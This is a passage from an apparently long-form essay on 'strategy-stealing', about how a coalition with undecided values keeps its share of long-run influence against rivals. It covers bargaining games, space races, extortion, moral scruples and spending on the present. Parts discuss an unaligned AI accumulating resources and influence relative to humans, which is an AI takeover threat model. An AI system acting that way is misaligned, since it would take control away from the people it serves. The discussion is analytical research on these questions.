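Two players, A and B, compete for a prize. A starts with a button that ends the game when pressed, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that nobody does. A can instead surrender, which gives B the prize, or pass. If A passes, B gets the button and the same three options, but pressing it now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B passes too, each has a 50% chance of winning.

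We can solve the game from the end:

1. Suppose A has passed. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B presses.
2. A can predict this. So passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2.
3. A surrenders.

B wins without pressing the button. Going second wouldn't help A either. If B has the button first, it knows that A would pass, since a coin toss is worth 2.5 to A. B therefore presses, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B and the coin toss only 1.5.

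Now suppose A places no value on B's win. Pressing is still worth 1.8 to A, but passing and surrendering are worth nothing, so A presses. Its chance of winning rises from zero to 60% because it no longer values B's win. A surrenders only if it values B's win at more than 1.8, and at any lower value it presses and accepts a 40% chance that nobody wins.

An undecided coalition is unusually likely to be in the position of the first A. It hasn't ruled out that its rival is right, so it has a reason to place some value on the rival winning, and doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It would have no such reason if its rival were a paperclip maximizer.

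### How close is the future to a fixed total?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the game was unrepresentative. He argued that once people have fully solved alignment, those who care about the long run care mostly about long-run resources, which are nearly fixed in amount. He allowed a few exceptions, such as *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy and destroys everything the change reaches.

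Dai answered with three more exceptions. The first was the black-hole example from the section on measuring influence, where pooling mass creates value. The second was war, which could ruin a large part of what everyone is competing for. Even the possibility of war lets the side that cares less about such losses make threats. The third was a wasteful race to settle space.

Greenblatt thought people would probably negotiate their way out of such a race. Dai replied that easy negotiation doesn't restore proportional shares. In the button game, nobody takes the risky action and no other outcome would be better for both players, but the cautious player still ends up with nothing.

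Dai is right about the logic, but how much it matters depends on the numbers. A surrenders only because it thinks B's win is two thirds as good as its own. Someone who cares only about the resources they hold would press instead, and would lose influence mainly because pressing destroys 40% of the prize on average.

### Burning one galaxy to win another

Dai described the space race with a second game. Two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for another one by burning what they own. If they burn amounts *a* and *b*, the first player ends up with

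(0.5 − *a*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The first part is what the player has left, and the second is the fraction of the new galaxy that it wins. The player benefits from burning a little more as long as it wins more than it uses up. The extra gain equals the extra loss when *b* / (*a* + *b*)² = 1. The players are in identical positions, so we can set *a* = *b*, which gives 1 / (4*a*) = 1 and *a* = 0.25.

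Each player burns half its holding, they split the new galaxy evenly, and each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy without a race, each would have finished with one galaxy.

The race leaves their shares equal, and a coalition that had already settled its values would waste just as much as one that hadn't. So this waste gives the coalition a reason to seek a truce but no reason to settle its values sooner.

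If the rival instead burns its entire half, the coalition's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of the old galaxy, which leaves it with 0.29 and wins it 0.29 of the new one. It then holds 45% of what remains, so its retained share is about 91%. But it has only 59% of what a truce would have given it, so when the total can shrink, share alone doesn't measure how well a coalition has done.

All these figures depend on how much a player gains by burning more than its opponent. In Dai's game, a player that burns twice as much gets two thirds of the new galaxy. Under a similar formula that gave it just under 52%, each player would burn only about 5% of its holding.

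### How much would a race through space consume?

The idea of a ruinous race comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of colonists who send "seeds" from star to star. In his model, nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so the first seed to land keeps the star.

Colonists start with varied aims, but after enough generations the front of the wave consists of those who sustain the highest average speed. Their colonies grow quickly and use that growth to launch seeds, most of which die on the way. On average, one seed from each colony survives to found another, so the growth only keeps the front moving.

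Dai asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving the interiors almost untouched. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said it would take a model to find out. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he made the mix of greedy and restrained colonists depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

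Greenblatt's best guess was that even a race without any negotiation would burn only a small fraction of resources. He thought a tiny fraction was enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, and that burning more would then achieve little. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously.

The calculations in *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) mostly support him on speed. By Sandberg's figures, one solar system's worth of mass and energy could send at least five million kilograms of probes toward every star in the reachable universe, at about 96% of the speed of light. Going faster soon brings little benefit. Raising a probe from 99.5% to nearly 99.9% of light speed roughly doubles the energy it needs but shortens a billion-year trip by only about 0.4%. At very high speeds, dust and radiation also destroy probes made of ordinary matter.

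Sandberg showed that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send the same space probes to the same places slightly faster and take everything. A majority coalition could therefore win far more than its proportional share, and a group with 49% of the resources could get nothing. The poorer group's best chances are to launch early in secret or concentrate on a few targets.

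The richer group loses its speed advantage once both sides reach the speed limit. After that, each extra probe is another chance to arrive first if the opponent's probe fails. Sandberg noted that sending extra probes for this reason could use up any amount of resources. Dai similarly pointed out that a side with nothing to gain from more speed can still send more colony ships and warships.

A race for speed probably wastes little, but a race to outnumber rivals might waste a lot. Sandberg concluded that settling space needn't waste much, but he warned that groups far apart can't enforce agreements, so bad rules at the start could lead to major waste. Resources may do far more good if people save them for the distant future, and Sandberg put the possible loss from using them too early at a factor of 10³⁰.

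### Launching before deciding

Greenblatt also worried that a rush to launch probes would put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. Sandberg's results suggest that some delay would do little harm. On a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by one part in a billion.

Gathering resources first can even win the race. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources sends a probe 200 light years in about 240 years. A poorer group would take about 360 years if it left at once, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. It beats its rival if it gathers for between seven and forty years. The richer group could have used the same plan, so the example shows only that leaving at once isn't always best.

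The coalition can also claim stars before it has settled its values, and its probes can wait there for orders. Instructions to wait take up little memory compared with the designs and star maps a probe needs anyway. If carrying them slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over a journey of ten billion light years. The coalition would have to trust the probes to obey orders that arrive millions of years later, so alignment and secure communication matter more than speed.

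### Rivals that don't want to stop

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In one, such as an ordinary arms race or a wasteful race for galaxies, every competitor would be better off if all held back. Each wants an agreement, but they may fail to reach one, perhaps because they don't trust each other. Better technology for making and checking promises might help.

Rivals with *locust-like values* want to grow and consume resources as ends in themselves. A paperclip maximizer wants to turn each new galaxy into paperclips, so it would welcome a deal not to waste galaxies. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster and not count that as a loss. It might also enjoy building weapons, in which case the coalition couldn't end an arms race by offering to disarm. Holding back in the hope that the locust will do the same is a mistake.

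The coalition can copy the locust for a while. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race for them will end. Until then, the coalition can burn resources whenever it would gain more than it burns. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, it can stop and use what it has left. The locust has a lasting advantage only where the fastest way to expand burns more than the coalition would gain.

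Carlsmith admits that the locust is a rather convenient opponent, because he can choose whichever values would beat the coalition's. Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely. But Carlsmith sees a gradual pressure toward them, since someone who starts to value growth for its own sake may compete slightly better. Competition could then produce locusts that nobody set out to create.

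A world of locusts might not be worthless. The locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and fight one another, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, there could be a great deal of it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but still thinks unrestrained competition could turn out very badly. Any value the coalition sees in a locust world makes defeat less terrible and resistance harder to justify, just as A's liking for B's win does.

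### Can the coalition defend what it has?

If a defender with modest resources can hold a galaxy against a much larger attack, the coalition can let locusts burn their own territory and keep the rest for itself. Greenblatt thinks it about 80% likely that, in most respects, defence has the advantage in space. He estimates that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained would therefore reduce the future's expected value by roughly 20%.

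An 80% retained share would be enough in the opening section's main example, where the coalition needs 56%, but not for a coalition that is already 80% likely to be right, which needs 89%. The 80% is also an average. The coalition might have a four-in-five chance of keeping nearly everything and a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything. Greenblatt agreed that serious safeguards would be necessary if defence turned out to be weak, and also until people knew whether it was.

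His 80% is a personal guess. Carlsmith, who hears confident claims about space warfare quite often, finds the confidence surprising.

Sandberg gives one reason to think defenders have the advantage. A defender who can turn matter into energy could destroy a star system's resources rather than let an invader have them. The invader would have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing, so someone who only wants resources has no reason to attack.

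A defender's threat to burn its own resources works less well against a locust. If the locust wants the resources consumed and doesn't mind who consumes them, carrying out the threat would give it what it wants. Even an ordinary invader has to be convinced that the coalition would burn its own home, which is hard for people who care about what they have built there.

### Threats to destroy everything

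Christiano gave an example in which 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y. The Y agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the X agents give in, their share falls from 99% to 50%, so they keep about 51% of what they had, which is below the 56% threshold.

The X agents can't copy this, because they have 99% to lose and only 1% to gain. How seriously they should take the threat depends on what they think the Y agents would do:

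- If value is proportional to resources, giving in is better when the chance that the Y agents would carry out the threat is above about 49%.
- If value grows only as the square root of resources, giving in is better above about 29%. People who are easy to satisfy are easier to blackmail.

This assumes the X agents will only ever face one threat. If they give in, another group with 1% can make the same demand. A firm policy of refusing removes the reason to threaten, but only for opponents who believe it and would rather keep their 1% than destroy the world. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem is. A majority could also stop the Y agents from getting the means to destroy the world, but this raises difficulties that the next section covers.

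Vacuum decay would make the problem worse if anyone could cause it. A group with almost no resources could then threaten everything, and the majority would have to watch everywhere such a group could reach.

### Copying a gamble

Other rivals don't want to destroy anything but don't mind risking it. Suppose a new technology doubles its user's resources but has a 10% chance of destroying everything. The coalition and a rival each hold half of all influence, and the rival uses the technology.

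If the coalition refuses to use it, the coalition's share falls to a third, and the chance that anything survives is 90%. Its expected share is then 30%, or 60% of its starting share. If the coalition copies the rival, both sides keep equal shares, but the chance that anything survives falls to 81%, assuming the two risks are independent. The coalition's expected share is then about 41%, or 81% of its starting share.

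So a coalition that counts only its own influence should copy the gamble. A coalition that thinks the rival's use of resources is more than about 54% as good as its own should refuse, because it would still highly value a surviving world that the rival controls. A reckless rival gains most from opponents who consider extinction worse than defeat.

Christiano doubted that recklessness matters much in practice. He thought it far easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Fewer people are trying to, but he thought there were enough of them to make deliberate destruction the larger danger. He added that this could change with technology. The example supports his caution, since its result comes entirely from the assumed 10%. At 1%, the coalition would lose about 2% of its starting share by copying.

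### Threats aimed at what people care about

A threat can target something the victim values rather than the whole world. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

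Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a few threats that are carried out could cancel much of the good in the future, if harm weighs more heavily than benefit or takes fewer resources to produce. For instance, if resources spent on harm do ten times as much bad as the same resources spent well would do good, using 5% of everything on harm would cancel more than half of the good done by the other 95%. The two also argue that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

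The essay recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. But the authors aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that did so, or that such a system would last. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth. Little has been published about it, partly because drawing attention to threats can make them more likely.

Being undecided may give the coalition some protection from blackmail, because it is harder to choose an effective threat without knowing what the coalition will finally care about. But almost any values the coalition might reach would count mass suffering as bad, so a blackmailer could still threaten that.

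### When trade stops helping

Groups that want different things can often gain more by trading than by fighting. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as much well-being as possible across the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other reachable galaxies, each group gets almost everything it wants.

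This works because the majority is nearly satisfied with one galaxy. Suppose instead that two groups each own 50 galaxies, each thinks twice as many would be twice as good, and each wants to use them for something the other considers worthless. Trading galaxies can't help, since any gain for one group is a loss for the other. Both could gain only by using the galaxies for something they both value. For example, beings who are both blissful and wise might satisfy one group that values bliss and another that values wisdom. But each group would have to consider the joint use more than half as good as its own favourite use, since it could otherwise devote its own 50 galaxies to that favourite. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely if each group's favourite use is very specific.

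Similar values can leave even less room for a deal. Two people who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

If a coalition waits to bargain until it has finished reflecting, a deal that would have contented its rivals early on may be worth little to them once they have grown rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who become extremely rich have already met their easily satisfied wants, and spend the rest of their money on wants that keep growing with their wealth. Some of these wants may be altruistic, but others could be for more galaxies to own as collector's items, or more shrines to themselves.

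The coalition can still make some trades before it knows its values. Other people will care where their resources are and when they get them, but the coalition mostly doesn't. It could let a group that loves the solar system have more of it, or let impatient people spend sooner, in return for a larger share of distant galaxies. It should keep enough nearby to protect the people reflecting on its values, and expect the best offers while its trading partners are still easy to please.

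## Methods a constrained coalition will not copy

Some strategies would work as well for the coalition as for its rival, but the coalition refuses to use them. An *unconstrained rival*, one willing to use methods or run risks that the coalition won't, might get rich by swindling pensioners, win a war by starving a city, or staff its mines with slaves. The coalition could do the same and get the same results, so Taylor's symmetry condition holds. But the answer to the sixth question on the checklist, whether the coalition would be willing to follow the matching policy, is no.

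### Rules, harm and doubt

Carlsmith lists several ways scruples could handicap good values. These suggest three reasons for refusing a method: a rule forbids it, it does harm, or the coalition is unsure whether it would approve of the method after reflection.

Someone with a rule against enslaving people won't enslave anyone, no matter what it would achieve. Philosophers call such rules *deontological constraints*. A group that has them knows in advance which methods it is giving up, so it can plan to do without those methods.

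A group without such rules may still refuse to build a labour camp because it counts the prisoners' suffering against the profits. But this reason gets weaker as the stakes rise. If the coalition hopes to win a share of the galaxies, almost any harm it could do on Earth this century will look small in comparison.

Doubt is different because it can stop a group that sees nothing wrong with a method today. Suppose a coalition that accepted slavery, as Aristotle did, had gathered resources with slave labor while it decided how to spend them. If it had reflected well, it would have learned that its wealth came from a crime it couldn't undo. A less reflective rival doesn't ask whether its methods are wrong, and Carlsmith points out that this can be an advantage even for someone who would be horrified if they did ask.

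This doubt affects a group most when it has postponed choosing its values, because it has to consider every set of values it might adopt. Suppose a coalition thinks it may adopt any of five moral views, each of which forbids two methods of gaining influence that the other four allow. If it refuses every method that any of the five forbids, it gives up ten methods, while a group committed to one of the views gives up two.

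The coalition could weigh its doubts about a method instead of rejecting every method it doubts. Suppose it would retain a 70% share if it refused a method and 100% if it used it. If reflection might conclude that using the method was wrong enough to cancel out everything the coalition achieved, using it is still the better bet as long as the chance of that verdict is below 30%. If the coalition would retain 95% by refusing, the chance has to be below 5%. So doubt is a good reason to avoid methods that bring small advantages, but it may not be enough when the advantage is large. The people who want to use the method will probably also be the ones estimating the chance, which is a reason to have some firm rules as well.

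### How well does violence work?

How much a coalition loses by refusing to use a method depends on how well that method works. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) tested the common assumption that ruthless methods work better for resistance movements. They collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, mostly attempts to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

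Later figures come from Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*. The table counts only full successes.

| Campaigns | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| 323 campaigns, 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 565 campaigns that began and ended in 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 (as of 2020) | under 34% | 8% |

Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often because more people will join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and because governments find it harder to justify shooting unarmed crowds. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent methods to make soldiers and police more likely to defect, but found no significant effect.

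They also admitted that their list may favour nonviolence, since a peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week is rarely recorded. Groups may also turn to violence where peaceful protest has little chance. Chenoweth reports that the gap remains after controlling for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength, but these controls can't rule out every difference between the two kinds of campaign.

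Terrorism seems to do worse still. Stephan and Chenoweth cite a 2006 study by Max Abrahms, who found that 28 terrorist groups had achieved 7% of their 42 policy objectives.

A coalition planning to gather influence has more reason to worry about the record of the governments these movements faced, which were often the unconstrained side and have been winning more often. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth puts much of the blame on the movements, which had shrunk from an average of 2.7% of the population at their peak in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010 and relied too much on street demonstrations. In a 2025 talk, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth stressed what governments had learned. They teach soldiers that protesters work for foreign enemies, pay off their inner circles, split the security forces so that they can't all defect together, and increasingly use AI for surveillance.

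Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. This is bleaker than Chenoweth's 2020 figure, perhaps because it covers a narrower set of movements and some later years. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* names South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh as exceptions. None of this favours switching to violence, since armed revolts have also become less successful. But a coalition can now rely less on public sympathy to make up for its scruples.

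### Democracies at war

Wars between states offer a second test, if we assume that democracies fight with more restraint. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won about three quarters of their wars since 1816, and 93% of those they started. Dictatorships won fewer than half. Reiter and Stam thought democracies won more often because elected leaders choose their wars carefully, knowing that voters punish defeat, and because soldiers from democracies show more initiative.

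Michael Desch objected the same year that many of these wars weren't fair tests. Sometimes the democracy was far stronger than its enemy, and sometimes a dictatorship on its side did much of the fighting, as the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. Reiter and Stam replied that their statistics already allowed for differences in strength. In 2009 Alexander Downes reanalysed their data, counting draws and separating countries that joined a war later from those attacked at the start, and found that the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant.

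The assumption that democracies fight with restraint is also shaky. Downes had earlier found that democracies were at least as likely as other states to attack civilians when a war dragged on and their losses mounted. So even if democracies do win more often, that doesn't show that a coalition can restrain itself without much reducing its chances of winning.

In a 2007 article, Downes also concluded that attacking civilians can help to win guerrilla wars, especially when the population and territory are small and the guerrillas get no outside help. One of his cases is the South African War of 1899–1902, in which the British burned Boer farms and moved the families into camps. About 28,000 Boers died there, most of them children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. The last Boer fighters surrendered in 1902. A government that refused to use these methods might have had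 to fight for longer or accept worse terms.

The evidence suggests that refusing to use violence often puts a group at only a slight disadvantage, but sometimes at a severe one. Nobody can use it to calculate what share of long-run influence a coalition would keep, because these researchers counted who won particular conflicts, not who gained influence in the long run. They also tell us very little about how much refusing to lie would disadvantage a coalition.

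### A short record

Free societies have done well in competition with dictatorships, and some people find this reassuring. Carlsmith answers that the record covers only about a hundred years and a small sample of possible political strategies. An untried strategy could be both more competitive and much less pleasant.

Adding more cases from the same century doesn't fully answer his point. The 565 campaigns took place in many countries, but every ruler in them needed large numbers of people to obey. In Serbia in 2000, according to Chenoweth, police who were ordered to fire on demonstrators pretended not to hear, and Slobodan Milošević fell. Obedient robot police would carry out such an order. No movement in the sample faced a ruler who had them, so the sample can't show whether a peaceful movement could defeat one.

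New technology could help the restrained side too, for example by making crimes easier to detect. We don't know which effect will be larger, so a coalition shouldn't assume past success rates will hold.

### Refusing to invest

The coalition's scruples can also cost it money. Wei Dai once turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation. He thought that backing another AI company would add to the risk of human extinction, and he didn't want to signal approval of its plans. When he described this in 2025, the company was planning a funding round at $170 billion. He gave it as a real example of the problem with strategy-stealing, which is that he can't copy an unaligned AI when it gains by doing something he considers unethical. In 2026 he called it his failure to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies.

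Suppose two funds each have $100 million, and one of them puts $1 million into such a company. The company's value grows 170-fold, but later share issues halve the fund's stake, leaving it worth $85 million. If nothing else changes, that fund now has $184 million and the other still has $100 million. The second fund declined to invest 1% of its money and ended up with 54% as much as the first. This example relies on hindsight, since most young companies don't grow like this, but a few refusals can evidently matter more than all the rest.

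In a related discussion, an early investor in the company defended his investment. He said the well-known founders had no trouble raising money, so his refusal would have changed little, while the profits let him give more to AI safety. He still took Dai's worry about signalling approval seriously. Critics answered that early money and endorsements matter more than later ones, partly because they help a company recruit, and that investors find it hard to criticize a company they partly own. The investor also admitted that he couldn't easily sell his stakes, which is a problem if the money is needed soon.

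Dai also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour. For a deferring coalition, avoiding that bias could matter as much as the money. In the opening section's main example, reflection has a 90% chance of reaching the right values. If refusing an investment leaves the coalition with 80% of its starting share, refusing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Investing preserves the whole share, but it is worse than refusing if the resulting bias lowers the chance of reaching the right values below 72%.

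The coalition could get part of the profit with less involvement by buying shares in large public companies that own stakes in AI developers. When investors trade shares among themselves on a big market, the company receives none of the money, and one more buyer hardly affects the price. This wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to profiting from the business at all. The gains would also be smaller, because the public companies do many other things and the biggest rise in value may come before a developer's own shares reach the market.

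### Stopping the rival

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano wrote that strong preferences about how to acquire resources probably break strategy-stealing, unless the majority can "agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". A minority lacks this option. Christiano didn't expect scruples to matter much in practice, because he thought most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he wasn't confident of that.

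To stop a rival, the majority has to agree on what to forbid. An undecided coalition may find this easier than agreeing on final values, since people with very different ideals can all oppose slavery. They will have more trouble agreeing on methods such as emotionally manipulative advertising, which some see as fraud and others as ordinary business.

The majority also has to catch offenders. Suppose a forbidden method doubles a rival's resources, and the rival cares only about how much it can expect to have. Even if the penalty is losing everything, using the method raises its expected resources unless the chance of getting caught is at least 50%. With a 25% chance, the rival can expect one and a half times what it started with.

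The majority also has to act in time. If a rival starts with 1% of all resources and doubles its share of them every year while everyone else's holdings stay constant, it overtakes the rest of the world combined in the seventh year. A majority that spent five years negotiating a treaty would face an opponent with about a quarter of all resources.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade met these difficulties in milder form. Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807, but planters in Cuba and Brazil went on buying captives. The navy then spent about sixty years intercepting slave ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain lost nearly 2% of national income a year and about 5,000 lives in the effort. The campaign helped to end the trade, but it also increased Britain's power. The navy bombarded Lagos in 1851, citing the slave trade as a justification,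 and Britain annexed the city ten years later.

### Tyranny and stagnation

Carlsmith considers much larger restrictions. To keep ruthless competitors from winning in the very long run, a society might have to forbid people to create agents with certain values, or limit military growth, reproduction, technology and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to escape a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

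People become grasping gradually, so the authorities would find it hard to decide when to step in, and would have to act against some who were only slightly more grasping than their neighbours. They would also have to foresee conflicts and disruptions inside their own system, and keep its values from drifting without stopping people from learning.

He sees two main ways for this to go wrong. The people who hold the power needed to suppress competitors could use it to become tyrants. Or they could act like guilds and monopolies, keeping newcomers out while they grow incompetent, until exploration and discovery stop. People who support strong control usually imagine the version they would like best, but they may get a different one.

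Control also has to reach every serious competitor. When a listener asked about alien civilizations, Carlsmith agreed that a society that had restrained itself could lose to one that hadn't. He guesses that no aliens are close enough to matter, but a country that limits only its own citizens has neighbours that are.

For a deferring coalition, stagnation is nearly as bad as tyranny, since both can end the reflection it is waiting for. Suppose enforcement would raise the coalition's retained share from 70% to 95%, but might produce a regime under which nothing of value survives. Enforcement is worth trying if the chance of such a regime is below about 26%. If enforcement would only raise the share from 90% to 95%, the chance has to be below about 5%.

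Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, despite the dangers. A listener said this sounds like the targeted limits liberal democracies already put on capitalism, and Carlsmith said his view wasn't deeply different. The comparison favours narrow bans on particular methods, enforced by officials whom courts and voters can remove. Such bans would be safer than a general power to suppress anyone who might become dangerous, though they would leave more gaps.

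### Accepting the loss or getting dirty hands

If enforcement is too dangerous or impossible, the coalition can accept a smaller share. A coalition that loses 5% of its remaining share to unconstrained rivals every decade stays above the main example's 56% threshold for about 110 years. This gives it time to reflect, but it can't wait indefinitely, and if a rival grows much faster, even a decade could be too long.

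The coalition's other option is to suspend its own limits. In his 1973 essay *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the philosopher Michael Walzer describes a political leader who has captured a rebel. The rebel probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, and the bombs will go off within a day. The leader believes torture is always wrong but orders it anyway. Walzer thinks the leader may have been right to give the order but is still guilty of a crime. He says a good politician in that position feels the guilt and doesn't pretend that the operation's success has removed it.

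Walzer thought that such a person should also be punished for what he did. He was drawn to Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose revolutionaries believe they must die in return for killing. People who break the law for moral reasons can expect the state to punish them, though, and usually no one punishes leaders who break moral rules for reasons of state.

Walzer's leader knows what he is trying to save, but a deferring coalition would be committing a known wrong for the sake of values it hasn't chosen. It could also excuse nearly anything by saying "we might need the influence later." So it should consider such a wrong only when the alternative is much worse than losing a few percentage points of influence, such as the near-certain loss of its ability to reflect at all.

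The coalition could also set a punishment in advance. For example, it could require anyone who orders a forbidden act to disclose it, face a court and give up any part in choosing the coalition's final values. Leaders would then have a reason not to claim an emergency they didn't believe in, and people who had grown used to such acts wouldn't decide how the coalition used its influence. But leaders would also have a reason to hide what they had done. And the coalition would keep the influence gained through these acts, so it would have to decide what it owed the victims.

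## Paying for what cannot wait

A coalition can also lose influence by looking after people. If it spends money on a hospital, it can't invest that money, and a rival that doesn't care about hospitals can invest everything it has.

About 60 million people die each year, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century or so, perhaps long before the coalition has finished reflecting. Suppose a woman wants her father's last months to be free of pain. A coalition that is a million times richer in 2150 could spare many other people pain, but her father will already be dead. Her wish reflects *present-directed values*, which are values about what happens now that later spending can't satisfy.

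This differs from impatience. An impatient person who wants a holiday this year might accept two next year instead, but nobody can offer the daughter a later substitute. People can feel the same urgency about strangers who are hungry or unjustly imprisoned, and about animals in factory farms.

### The moral case against waiting

In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), King answered clergymen who had called his protests against segregation "unwise and untimely". According to Beacon Broadside's *Why We Can't Wait* (2014), the eight clergymen, all white, wanted to fight segregation in the courts rather than the streets. King developed the letter's ideas into his 1964 book *Why We Can't Wait*.

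King wrote that he had never joined a campaign that was well timed in the eyes of people who hadn't suffered from segregation. For Black Americans, he said, "wait" had "almost always meant 'never.'" The people who recommended patience weren't the ones harmed by the delay. A coalition that puts off deciding its values is in the same position as the clergymen King was answering if its members are comfortable and can take as long as they like to think.

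The Christian Science Monitor's *Martin Luther King on when to act* reprints a passage in which King also rejects the idea that time cures injustice by itself. He thought time was neutral, and that people of ill will had used it much better than people of good will. This point concerns influence as well as morality, because a coalition that leaves an injustice alone may find the people defending it stronger later.

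Unlike King, the coalition doesn't know what it wants, but that is a weak reason to delay feeding starving people. If the coalition is 97% sure today that it should feed them, and would be 98% sure after a century of reflection, the reflection makes the money only about 1% more useful. Waiting may still be right because invested money grows.

Some philosophers would say that growth isn't a good enough reason to wait either. In Peter Singer's 1972 example, you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, and you should save the child even though wading in will ruin your clothes. Few of us would excuse a man who let the child drown so that he could put the money toward rescuing two children next century.

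T. M. Scanlon's theory of morality helps explain why. He holds that we should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject, and that we should compare people's objections one by one without adding them up. A sick child whom the coalition leaves to die has a very strong objection, while the people who would have lived in an extra galaxy have none if they never exist. The nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen made a similar complaint about revolutionaries who asked the living to suffer for a distant goal. He asked whether they meant to turn people into caryatids, the carved figures that hold up buildings, so that others could one day dance on the floor above.

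Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on its date. If you could save either one person from torture in ten years or two in a hundred years, they think you should clearly save the two. They estimate that £10,000 spent on the best health charities saves about four lives. If £1 billion of grants could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, £10,000 of those grants could do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. They add that you are morally required to choose the option with much better effects when it requires little more sacrifice from you.

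Their reasoning includes the four deaths in the total but gives the four people no special claim, which Scanlon would say they have. Someone can agree with Scanlon and still put most of a large fortune into the future, because these claims don't obviously require giving everything away. But a budget of zero for the present is hard to defend, so the coalition needs to know what a larger one would cost.

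### What a generous majority loses

In the section "Other preferences", *The strategy-stealing assumption* returns to its opening case, in which humans have 99% of the resources and the AI has 1%. Suppose the AI devotes all its resources to influencing the future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs. Humans then spend 9.9 units on the future and the AI spends 1, so the AI accounts for about 9% of the resources spent on influencing it.

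The result depends heavily on the tenth:

| Fraction humans devote to the future | AI's share of future-directed resources | Humans' retained share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 10% | 9% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

Humans could spend almost 99% of their resources on the present and still clear the opening section's 56% threshold. A coalition that started with half of all resources could spend only about 62% of its own.

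Christiano suggested counting only people's preferences about the long run. People who care mainly about the present spend their resources and get what they wanted, and they make up a smaller part of the group competing for the future. An AI that cares more about the future gains a one-time advantage, but after that, he thought, strategy-stealing works as before.

Wei Dai found this too glib. After reflection, people might wish they had given the long run much more weight and spent less on the present. In that case, even a one-time loss could take away much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who don't understand or care about the long run, and about AI giving them new ways to mess it up. He was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which is worse than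 spending them.

Dai's worry is stronger than the 9% figure suggests, because a tenth is probably too high an estimate of what people set aside for the far future. Few people save even 1% of their income for what happens in a thousand years, though some of what they save for other reasons will pass to their descendants. Still, the table overstates the damage if we read every lost point as waste. The coalition spent the money on easing pain, and it should count that as a benefit unless it later decides that easing pain was worthless.

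### Paying once or paying every year

The loss may not happen only once. Suppose the coalition and the AI both earn 6% a year on their capital. The AI reinvests all of it. The coalition spends half on the present, so its capital grows by 3% a year. The AI's capital grows relative to the coalition's at about 3% a year, and with continuous compounding it closes a gap of 99 to 1 in

ln(99) / 0.03 ≈ 153 years.

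The coalition drops below the 56% threshold after about 146 years. If it had started with half of everything, it would reach that point in 32 years.

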